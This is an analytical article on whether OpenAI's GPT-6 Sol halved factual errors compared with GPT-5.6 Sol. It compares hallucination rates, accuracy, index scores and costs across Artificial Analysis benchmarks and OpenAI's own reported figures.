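
Artificial Analysis found a smaller improvement. On AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, GPT-6 Sol gives fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a drop of at most about a third, judging from the published figures. The more expensive GPT-6 Astra cut wrong answers by about half on the same test.

### What AA-Omniscience asks

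The version of *AA-Omniscience* in use in September 2026 had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics, according to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. They are hard enough that the most accurate model in early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of them right.

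The test is closed-book, so a model has to answer from what it retained in training. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists the current version as open-answer and without tools. In an open-answer test, the model writes its own reply instead of choosing from a list, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

Each reply can be right, wrong, partial or an abstention. The few partial answers count as neither right nor wrong.

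Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of the questions when it launched the test in November 2025 and kept the other 90% private. A model that gets 60% right would gain only about 4 percentage points by memorising all the public ones. The questions are also older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody could have chosen them based on that model's mistakes. This is an advantage over OpenAI's flagged conversations, some of which may contain GPT-5.6 Sol's errors.

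Artificial Analysis designs and runs the test itself, but its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) states that the firm supported OpenAI with evaluations of the GPT-5.6 models before their release.

### Three scores from the same answers

The firm calculates three scores:

- **Accuracy** = correct answers ÷ all questions
- **Hallucination rate** = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)
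- **AA-Omniscience Index** = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The index adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none when the model declines to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. When the test came out, only three models scored above 0, and the best scored 4.8. By early September 2026, the best score was 44.

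The hallucination rate is calculated only from the questions that a model didn't get right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A rate of 60% means that the model answered 60% of those questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 40%.

With accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h*, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is

(1 − *a*) × *h*

This share most closely matches OpenAI's measure, which is the share of answers that contain a factual error. The hallucination rate can change quite differently, as these hypothetical results for 100 questions show.

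| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows less, always guesses | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Knows more, always guesses | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| Knows less, guesses half the time | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Knows very little, hardly ever guesses | 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 4 |

Two models that always guess both have a hallucination rate of 100%, even if one is better informed and makes half as many mistakes as the other. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost certainly declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

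Learning a new fact can even raise a model's hallucination rate. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 60%. If an update lets it correctly answer a question it used to decline, the rate rises to 24 out of 39, or about 62%, though it still gives 24 wrong answers.

### The published results

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Astra on 9 September and on GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Each article compares the new model with an older one at max reasoning effort. Neither discusses GPT-6 Luna.

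| Model, at max effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 4 points below Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60% | 8 points below GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% | 8 points above GPT-6 Sol |

GPT-6 Sol's rate was 60%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative fall of 35%. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be 46%, and none of the three newer models got that low. A rate of 60% can't be half of any earlier model's, because that model's rate would have to be 120%. Chance doesn't explain the shortfall, since with 6,000 questions the 95% margin of error on GPT-6 Sol's rate is about 2 points.

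In its article on Astra, the firm wrote that the model "hallucinates half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol". This is a different claim from OpenAI's, about a different model, and it came out 13 days earlier. It also slightly overstates the drop, because a fall from 92% to 51% is a 45% reduction.

### Did the share of wrong answers fall by half?

To work out the share of wrong answers, we need each model's accuracy. The two articles describe only how accuracy changed, but the firm's other results narrow down the levels. Writing the index as a fraction *I*, the formulas above give

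*a* = (*I* + *h*) ÷ (1 + *h*)

In early September, Astra ranked first on the index at high effort, with a score of 44, and third at xhigh effort, with 43. Its score at max effort wasn't in the top three, so it can't have been much above 43. Given that limit and a hallucination rate of 51%, its accuracy was at most 63%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was at most 59%.

When GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July, Artificial Analysis found that it scored slightly higher on the index than GPT-5.5, which had scored 20. With a hallucination rate of 92%, a score above 20 requires an accuracy of at least 58%. This lower limit is close to the upper limit, so GPT-5.6 Sol got about 58% or 59% of the questions right, and Astra about 62% or 63%.

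GPT-6 Sol's accuracy is harder to determine, but it was probably at most 59%. Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy in September with 67%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard shows that Fable 5.1 was still ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on the revised test the firm introduced in October. If GPT-6.1 Sol was also behind Fable 5.1 on the September questions, it got at most 67% right, which implies the 59% limit for GPT-6 Sol.

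The next table shows these estimates as results per 100 questions. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol each have one row for the highest likely accuracy and one for a lower but plausible accuracy.

| Model, at max effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol, highest likely accuracy | 59 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Sol, if it got 50% right | 50 | 30 | 20 |
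| GPT-6.1 Sol, highest likely accuracy | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, if GPT-6 Sol got 50% right | 58 | 23 | 19 |

Astra therefore gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol gave at most about 35% fewer, and about 21% fewer if it got only half of the questions right. With a hallucination rate of 60%, GPT-6 Sol would have needed an accuracy of about 68% to give half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is higher than the accuracy of any model on the September leaderboard. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy would then have been 76%.

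GPT-6 Sol could have given at least as many wrong answers as its predecessor only if its accuracy was about 37% or lower. That would put GPT-6.1 Sol at 45%, about 18 points behind Astra, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's description of GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence", so some improvement is much more likely.

Across the whole range of plausible accuracies, GPT-6.1 Sol gave roughly a quarter fewer wrong answers than GPT-6 Sol. It gave about 40% to 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, but on this test that description fits GPT-6.1 Sol better.

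When it announced the revised test, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that it had corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model's correct reply can be marked wrong. When this happens equally often to two models, the percentage difference between their error rates looks smaller. But to hide a halving of mistakes, correct replies from both Sol models would have to be marked wrong on about 12 of every 100 questions, even if GPT-6 Sol's accuracy were at the top of its likely range.

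### Most of the improvement came from declining to answer

Astra gave about 19 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 4 more right ones. The other 15 or so, nearly four fifths of the reduction, became abstentions or partial answers.

GPT-6 Sol probably improved only in this share. Its accuracy was at best about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's and may well have been lower, since cheaper models are often smaller and smaller models tend to recall fewer facts. If it got 50% of questions right, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also 9 fewer right ones. Its index score would then be 20, a point below GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated 21, despite its lower hallucination rate.

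Declining to answer can still help the user. A lawyer who asks for the deadline to file an appeal is better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong date, because the lawyer will then look it up. But the lawyer is no better off if the newer model declines a question that the older one would have answered correctly.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also easy to improve on in this respect. It declined or partly answered only about 3 questions in 100, and Artificial Analysis noted in July that its hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5.5's. A successor with the same knowledge could avoid many errors by declining to answer questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had guessed.

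Astra and GPT-6 Sol show a similar pattern, which fits OpenAI's statement at launch that it had trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's. OpenAI hasn't said whether those methods reward models for declining to answer, but the results look as if they do.

### Why models guess in the first place

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, attribute models' factual errors partly to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. A model can learn spelling well this way because spelling follows patterns, but it has little to go on for a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern, if it has met that birthday only once. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about a fifth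 of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the model's failure to admit that it lacks the fact. Most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

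They propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is more than zero when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

| Scoring | Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
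|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0 | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience Index | 1 | 50% |
| A stricter test | 3 | 75% |
| A very strict test | 9 | 90% |

A model should therefore answer a question on the AA-Omniscience Index only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's high hallucination rate suggests that it answered many questions it had less than a 50% chance of getting right. Declining those questions would have raised its index score, even though it would have lost some correct guesses.

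Unlike accuracy alone, OpenAI's flagged-conversation evaluation counts factual errors but, as far as OpenAI has explained, gives no credit for correct statements. A model could therefore improve its score by declining more requests, and would get a perfect score by declining them all. AA-Omniscience shows that GPT-6 Sol declines more often than its predecessor, at least on hard questions without search.

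### How OpenAI could still have found a halving

None of this shows that OpenAI's figure is wrong, because its test differs in ways that could produce a larger improvement.

Models cannot look anything up during the AA-Omniscience test. If OpenAI's test allowed web searches, a model that had become better at finding and reading sources would make fewer mistakes on it, but AA-Omniscience would not measure that improvement.

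AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall specialised facts. In a real conversation, a model can also misread the question, mix up two people, get a sum wrong or accept a user's false assumption. A developer can reduce these errors without teaching the model more facts. They may well be common in flagged conversations, since users can often spot them without looking anything up.

In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by leaving out the claims it doubts. A reply on AA-Omniscience usually depends on one fact, so a model that is unsure of it has to guess or decline. For example, if a long answer contains ten independent claims, eight of them 99% likely to be true and two 80% likely, it has a 41% chance of containing an error. Without the two doubtful claims, the chance is 8%. The reader loses two details that were probably true, but OpenAI's error count doesn't measure that loss.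 If a model declined two in every ten questions on AA-Omniscience, each of which it had an 80% chance of answering correctly, its accuracy would drop by 16 points.

Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rates at max reasoning effort, whereas OpenAI found its largest gains at very low settings. More computing doesn't necessarily help a model recall facts, and on the September leaderboard Astra did slightly better at high effort than at xhigh. The gap between the two Sols on AA-Omniscience could therefore be considerably larger or smaller at low or medium effort.

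A developer who uses GPT-6 Sol through the API to answer specialised questions from memory, without search, should expect something closer to the AA-Omniscience result. OpenAI's test is probably the better guide for typical ChatGPT questions, although how OpenAI selected the conversations may have inflated the improvement.

### Later models on a revised test

The revised test, AA-Omniscience v1.1, came out on 27 October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that it had made public or that had become too easy, and added new ones. Index scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median change was 0.6, so some models must have lost much more than others.

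Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates on v1.1 of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at max effort. The earlier figures were 51% for Astra and 60% for Sol, but the questions have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't reliably show that Astra got worse or that Sol kept improving. Removing a question that a model had answered correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate, but adding one that it answers wrongly raises the rate, and adding one that it declines lowers it.

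Comparisons within v1.1 are sound, and they show that OpenAI's models still guess more than some of their rivals. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 at high effort and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly, and only Claude Fable 5.2 beats it on accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 68%, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably got at least that share right. But its hallucination rate is 59%, so it could still have answered as many as 19% of the questions wrongly, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's share.

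GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of questions about software code. Artificial Analysis found that it was more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of its answers, a fault that a count of false statements would not include.

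## How did Sol and Luna score on wider benchmarks?

On tests of completing tasks, GPT-6 Sol does about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol at about half the cost. The scores don't show that it fails half as many tasks. On one of the tests OpenAI chose, it scored slightly higher than a July figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. On two others, it scored lower than earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the test versions may differ.

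### The tests OpenAI chose

Besides factuality, OpenAI reported results on several tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. Five of them matter most here:

- **AutomationBench** is the business-workflow test on which GPT-6 Sol, at xhigh effort, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 9% of the cost per task.
- **Agents' Last Exam** consists of long assignments from professional work. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.4% at max effort.
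- **FrontierCode**, by the coding company Cognition, asks for a change to a real software project. The grade depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Version 2.0 came out in October, so OpenAI's September results come from an older version.
- **DeepSWE v1.1** consists of software-engineering tasks. GPT-6 Sol scored 68.8%.
- **OSWorld 2.0** tests whether a model can operate a computer through long workflows, 108 of them according to the data company Snorkel AI. GPT-6 Sol scored 60.5% on the offline version, which presumably leaves out tasks that need live websites.

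The comparison with Claude Opus 5 was already out of date at launch. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), a commentary written the day after, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 roughly ninety minutes before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could hardly have run Opus 5.5 through its benchmarks in that time, but anyone choosing a model that day could already pick it.

GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and the same as Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5, as Franzen pointed out. Sonnet 5 would therefore have been the closer match on price.

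The 9% figure applies only to AutomationBench. Gangwar left the test's name out of the summary at the top of the Android Authority article, which makes it look as if Sol beats Opus 5 at 9% of the cost on any kind of work.

### Did failed tasks halve?

If GPT-6 Sol made half as many mistakes of every kind as its predecessor, it should fail far fewer tasks. The table compares its scores with earlier scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and counts the difference between each score and 100% as failure.

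| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Change in failures | Score needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 56.4% | 6% fewer | 76.8% |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 68.8% (v1.1) | 14% more | 86.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 60.5% (offline) | 15% more | 82.9% |

None of these pairs is a controlled comparison, and the OSWorld pair is the weakest. The 65.7% comes from the Astra announcement, where OpenAI simulated how long each model took and put GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes per task. OpenAI didn't call that version of the test "offline". If the offline version has a different mix of tasks, that difference may account for the entire 5-point gap.

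OSWorld scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% for "binary accuracy", which counts only fully completed workflows. OpenAI's higher figures may include credit for partly finished workflows. In that case, 39.5% would be the share of credit that GPT-6 Sol missed, and the share of workflows it failed to complete would be higher.

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) of 13 July gives the 72.7% on DeepSWE as the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, without a version number. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) includes a copy of the June leaderboard with separate tabs for v1 and v1.1, so two versions already existed by then. The leaderboard also gives margins of error on its 113 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 70%, give or take 4 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 67%, give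 or take 6. GPT-6 Sol's shortfall of 3.9 points is about the size of those margins, so it is weak evidence that the model got worse at coding. But if GPT-6 Sol had made half as many mistakes, it would have scored almost 14 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap much larger than those margins.

On a hard test such as AutomationBench, halving failures can require a large gain in score. The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.6 Sol in first place in July with 18.1%, so it failed nearly 82% of the time. A successor that doubled that score to 36% would have only 22% fewer failures. To halve them, it would need to score 59%.

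### Two scores for the same exam

Agents' Last Exam looks like the best of the three pairs, but GPT-5.6 Sol has two very different scores on it. Reports in July gave it 53.6%, while The Aggregate Digest listed a pass rate of 30.6%, the highest of 20 models. A pass rate normally counts only the tasks a model completes to the required standard. The higher figure is probably an average that includes credit for partial work.

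GPT-6 Sol's 56.4% could in principle be an average score or a pass rate. If it is an average score, the missing credit fell from 46.4% to 43.6%, or by 6%. If it is a pass rate, the share of tasks failed fell from 69.4% to 43.6%, or by 37%, which would be a large improvement but still not a halving.

The choice matters even more for mistakes made during a task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with the same independent chance *p* of a mistake, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Halving *p* changes this to (1 − *p*/2)^*n*, which is close to the square root of the old success rate when *p* is small.

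| GPT-5.6 Sol's score | Expected score if mistakes per step halve | GPT-6 Sol's score | Implied fall in mistakes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.6% | 73% | 56.4% | 8% |
| 30.6% | 55% | 56.4% | 52% |

The 56.4% figure is more plausibly compared with 53.6%, which would mean a small improvement. Comparing it with the pass rate of 30.6% would give almost exactly the halving that OpenAI reported for factual errors, but this is very likely a coincidence. The pass rate would have had to rise from 30.6% to 56.4% in about ten weeks, while Artificial Analysis found almost no change in general capability.

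The model of fatal mistakes is too simple for real work, because an agent can often notice an error and fix it. But it explains how factual errors can halve while failures fall by only 6%. An agent can also fail because it runs out of time, misunderstands the assignment or writes a program that doesn't work. If factual errors caused an eighth of the failures, halving them would prevent about 6% of failures.

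### One point more on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs a set of tests itself and combines the results into a single score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Shortly before a revision in October, the index had ten tests, including office assignments, work in a command-line terminal, scientific programming, physics problems, difficult exam questions, reasoning over long documents and AA-Omniscience, the factual test on which GPT-6 Sol gave fewer wrong answers than its predecessor.

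GPT-6 Sol scored 48 on this index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, according to Digital Matters. Artificial Analysis' own pages support this. *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 47 and Astra at 53, both at max effort. In its article of 29 September, the firm put GPT-6.1 Sol 4 points above GPT-6 Sol, 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 below Astra, so GPT-6 Sol must be about a point ahead of its predecessor.

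| Model, at max effort | Intelligence Index, September | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |

A one-point gain is close to the smallest difference such an index can detect. The scores are rounded, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 points. Scores can also shift slightly over time. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from 58 in late October to 59 three weeks later.

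Fewer hallucinations may account for the whole gain. In the October version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Sol's hallucination rate was 32 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the weight was similar in September, the lower rate would have added 1.6 points, and the combined score on the rest of the index would have been flat or slightly down.

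Some of the tests use Elo ratings, which the firm calculates from direct comparisons between models' work, so subtracting 48 from 100 doesn't give a failure rate. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gained about 80 Elo points over GPT-6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and this counted as a gain of 4 points on that test. On the usual Elo formula, a lead of 80 means that graders would prefer the stronger model's work about 61% of the time, but it doesn't show how often either model's work is good enough to use.

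GPT-6 Sol scored lower than Opus 5.5, the newest Claude, and the size of the gap depends on the effort setting. The reported scores were 47.5 for GPT-6 Sol and 51.2 for Opus 5.5 at default effort. At max effort, Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September, 10 points ahead of GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI compared Sol with Opus 5, which made Sol look more competitive than a comparison with Opus 5.5 a few days later would have.

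### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software-engineering work in a command-line terminal. This is one of the largest gaps between the two models.

In Snorkel AI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.6% of tasks on the older Terminal-Bench 3.0, second to Claude Opus 5. Two Claude models listed for both versions each scored 10 or 11 points higher on version 4.0.

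| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | About 45%, if it gained as much as the Claude models |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 58.2% |

If GPT-6.1 Sol did no better than Astra, GPT-6 Sol solved at most about 46%, roughly the same as this estimate for its predecessor. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two models and Artificial Analysis may run the test differently from Snorkel AI.

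Still, it is enough to show that GPT-6 Sol did not halve its predecessor's failures. To do that, it would have needed to solve about 72% of the tasks, which would put GPT-6.1 Sol at about 84%, far above Astra.

### Half the cost

OpenAI cut Sol's token prices by 50%, and Artificial Analysis independently measured a similar fall in the cost of a task, from $1.99 to $1.05, or 47%.

The saving came entirely from the price cut. If GPT-6 Sol had used as many tokens as its predecessor, an average task would have cost just under $1.00 at the lower prices. It cost about 6% more than that, so the model probably used slightly more tokens.

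GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost five times as much as GPT-6 Sol's, but a task costs only about three times as much. At Sol's prices, Astra's work would have cost about $0.65 per task, so Astra uses roughly 40% fewer tokens on the same tasks. A stronger model can often finish with fewer attempts, so price per token is a poor guide to total cost.

GPT-6.1 Sol did the same work for even less money, although it wrote 10% to 30% more output than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI had raised the discount on cached input, which is text that a model has already processed and can reuse, from 90% to 95%. Agents reread the same instructions and files many times, so a small change in this discount can have a large effect on cost.

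An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the new prices were permanent, and the company attributed the saving to improvements in caching and in how it runs the models. Digital Matters cautioned that OpenAI had calculated its 50% saving from promotional prices for GPT-5.6, which had already changed at least twice in 2026.

Long requests can eliminate the saving. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the entire request once its input exceeds 272,000 tokens. With GPT-6 Sol, 270,000 tokens of input cost $0.54, and 280,000 cost $1.12.

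The launch gave customers of GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the previous generation, a better model at almost the same price. Terra cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Sol cost slightly less per token. In July, Artificial Analysis scored Terra 4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the old flagship, and GPT-6 Sol was slightly better than that flagship.

### Did Luna get worse?

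Digital Matters reported that GPT-6 Luna scored 2 points below GPT-5.6 Luna. That loss is on the Coding Agent Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to measure programming. Sol's gain of 1 point is on a separate measure, the Intelligence Index, though the article's introduction puts the two results side by side as if they came from the same scale.

The Coding Agent Index scores a model together with the program it works through, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol led the index with 80, and Terra followed with 77, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

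Artificial Analysis' own article on GPT-6.1 Sol, published a week after the launch, doesn't include a result for Luna, so Digital Matters remains the source for the 2-point loss. The claim is plausible. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by half for input and 58% for output, and a developer might accept slightly weaker coding in exchange, especially since Luna is meant for simple jobs where coding matters little.

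Luna's 2-point decline is also small for this index, where a change of effort setting can make a bigger difference. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher at xhigh effort than at max.

Franzen wrote that both new models improved on benchmarks over their predecessors. This is consistent with the loss on the Coding Agent Index, since a model can gain on most tests and lose on one. The available scores therefore don't support a conclusion as broad as "Luna got worse." GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in July, but that score isn't useful for judging GPT-6 Luna, because Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests by the time GPT-6 Luna came out.

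GPT-6 Sol's coding results were modest too. Based on the gaps reported in the article on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol at max effort scored 5 points below Astra on the Coding Agent Index. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh effort scored a point above Astra for less than 15% of the cost per task.

### Why OpenAI's results look better

OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam, DeepSWE and OSWorld are not much higher than earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented the new model as a clear step up, while Digital Matters called its capability flat, so their disagreement is mostly one of emphasis.

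Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. OpenAI highlighted computer use, among other areas, at launch, but none of the ten tests in the September index resembles OSWorld, in which a model operates a desktop. If Sol improved mainly at computer use, the index would have missed much of the gain. The OSWorld scores don't support that explanation, but they may come from different versions of the test.

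OpenAI also chose the rival model and the effort settings for its comparisons, and a developer has an incentive to choose ones that favour its own model. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every company's models. The one-point gain it measured is therefore the better estimate of how much general capability changed, while OpenAI's results are more informative about particular kinds of work.

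OpenAI and Artificial Analysis agree much more closely on GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI described "substantial improvements over GPT‑6 Sol" and performance close to Astra's, and Artificial Analysis measured a 4-point gain and a 1-point gap to Astra. So most of the progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and the end of September came with GPT-6.1 Sol rather than GPT-6 Sol.

### Scores from different versions don't mix

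Artificial Analysis replaces tests that have become too easy for models, which can change a model's score by more than 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored 59 in July, 61 at the start of September and 47 later that month. Comparing its July score with GPT-6 Sol's 48 would make the new model look 11 points worse.

The gaps between models change as well. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis scored both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. Six days later, its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead on a newer version of the benchmark. The older version probably had too many questions that both models could answer, so it captured little of the stronger model's advantage.

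The next table shows how much the contents changed, with the tests grouped into the four areas that Artificial Analysis introduced with v5 on 27 October. Each area counts for a quarter of v5. The v4.1.1 list comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*.

| Area | v4.1.1, early September | Last tests before v5 | v5, from 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | GDPval-AA v2, τ³-Banking | GDPval-AA v2.1, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf |
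| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode | Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode | Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 2.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond, CritPt | CritPt | CritPt v2, Terminal-Bench-Science |
| General | Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR | Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR | HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience v1.1 |

Version 5 changed or dropped every test in version 4.1.1. It also relies more on private material, with 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are secret.

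Costs from July and September aren't comparable either. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task in July and $1.99 in September, most likely because the newer tasks take longer. In September, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 per task, about half as much as its predecessor, but comparing that with the July figure would show no saving.

The same problem affects Sol's later scores. GPT-6 Sol scored 48 in September and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in November, but only 6 of the 9 additional points came from the newer models. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.1 Sol added 4 and GPT-6.2 Sol added 2. The other 3 came from the firm's switch to v5, which raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 52 to 55. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which uses one continuous scale to follow models across such changes.

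## Can the halving be combined with OpenAI's other error figures?

The halving can't be reliably combined with OpenAI's other error figures. In August, OpenAI reported that answers with a factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. If GPT-6 Sol halved the remaining errors, it would make about 16% as many mistakes as GPT-5.5 Instant. But the 68% comes from different prompts, and OpenAI probably used an older version of GPT-5.6 Sol as its baseline in September.

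### The figures from May to September

| Date in 2026 | New model | Baseline | Prompts | What OpenAI counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Probably GPT-5.3 Instant | One group of prompts, unclear which | "Inaccuracies" | 37.3% fewer |
| 6 August, announcement | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Financial, medical and legal | Answers with at least one factual error | About 68% fewer |
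| 6 August, system card | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three sets, including flagged conversations | False claims, and answers with at least one | Roughly 60% lower |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, probably the July version | Flagged conversations | Most likely answers with at least one factual error | About half |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Unclear, possibly flagged conversations | Answers with factual errors | From 11.4% to 7.7% |

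SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the May figure when GPT-5.5 Instant launched. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant about two months earlier, so that model is the likely baseline. The "inaccuracies" counted seem to be individual false statements, but they could also be faulty answers.

OpenAI published two sets of results for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 68% appeared in the announcement, where OpenAI also gave a figure of 62% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the system card, OpenAI described three sets of difficult prompts:

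- **Factuality-heavy:** prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts
- **User-flagged failures:** the same kind of conversations as in September
- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

A language model with web access graded the answers in August, so a similar grader probably graded the September answers. OpenAI calculated both claim-level and response-level error rates, said that Sol had cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets, and called Sol's improvements statistically significant. The 68% in the announcement is presumably the response-level result for the high-stakes set, since both cover the same subjects.

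*OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reported that, for GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of lower-effort answers with factual errors fell from 11.4% to 7.7%. That is a relative reduction of 32%, or 37 fewer faulty answers per 1,000.

### Where the 16% comes from

Relative reductions multiply. If 68% of the errors disappear and then half of the rest do, the share left is

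(1 − 0.68) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.16

If the calculation is extended to include May's 37.3% at the start and GPT-6.1 Sol's 32% at the end, GPT-6.1 Sol would make about 93% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.3 Instant, after only about seven months.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if GPT-5.6 Sol has the same error rate in both comparisons, as the new model in one and the baseline in the other. For that, OpenAI would have to test the same version of the model on the same prompts, count errors the same way, and use the same reasoning effort and product settings.

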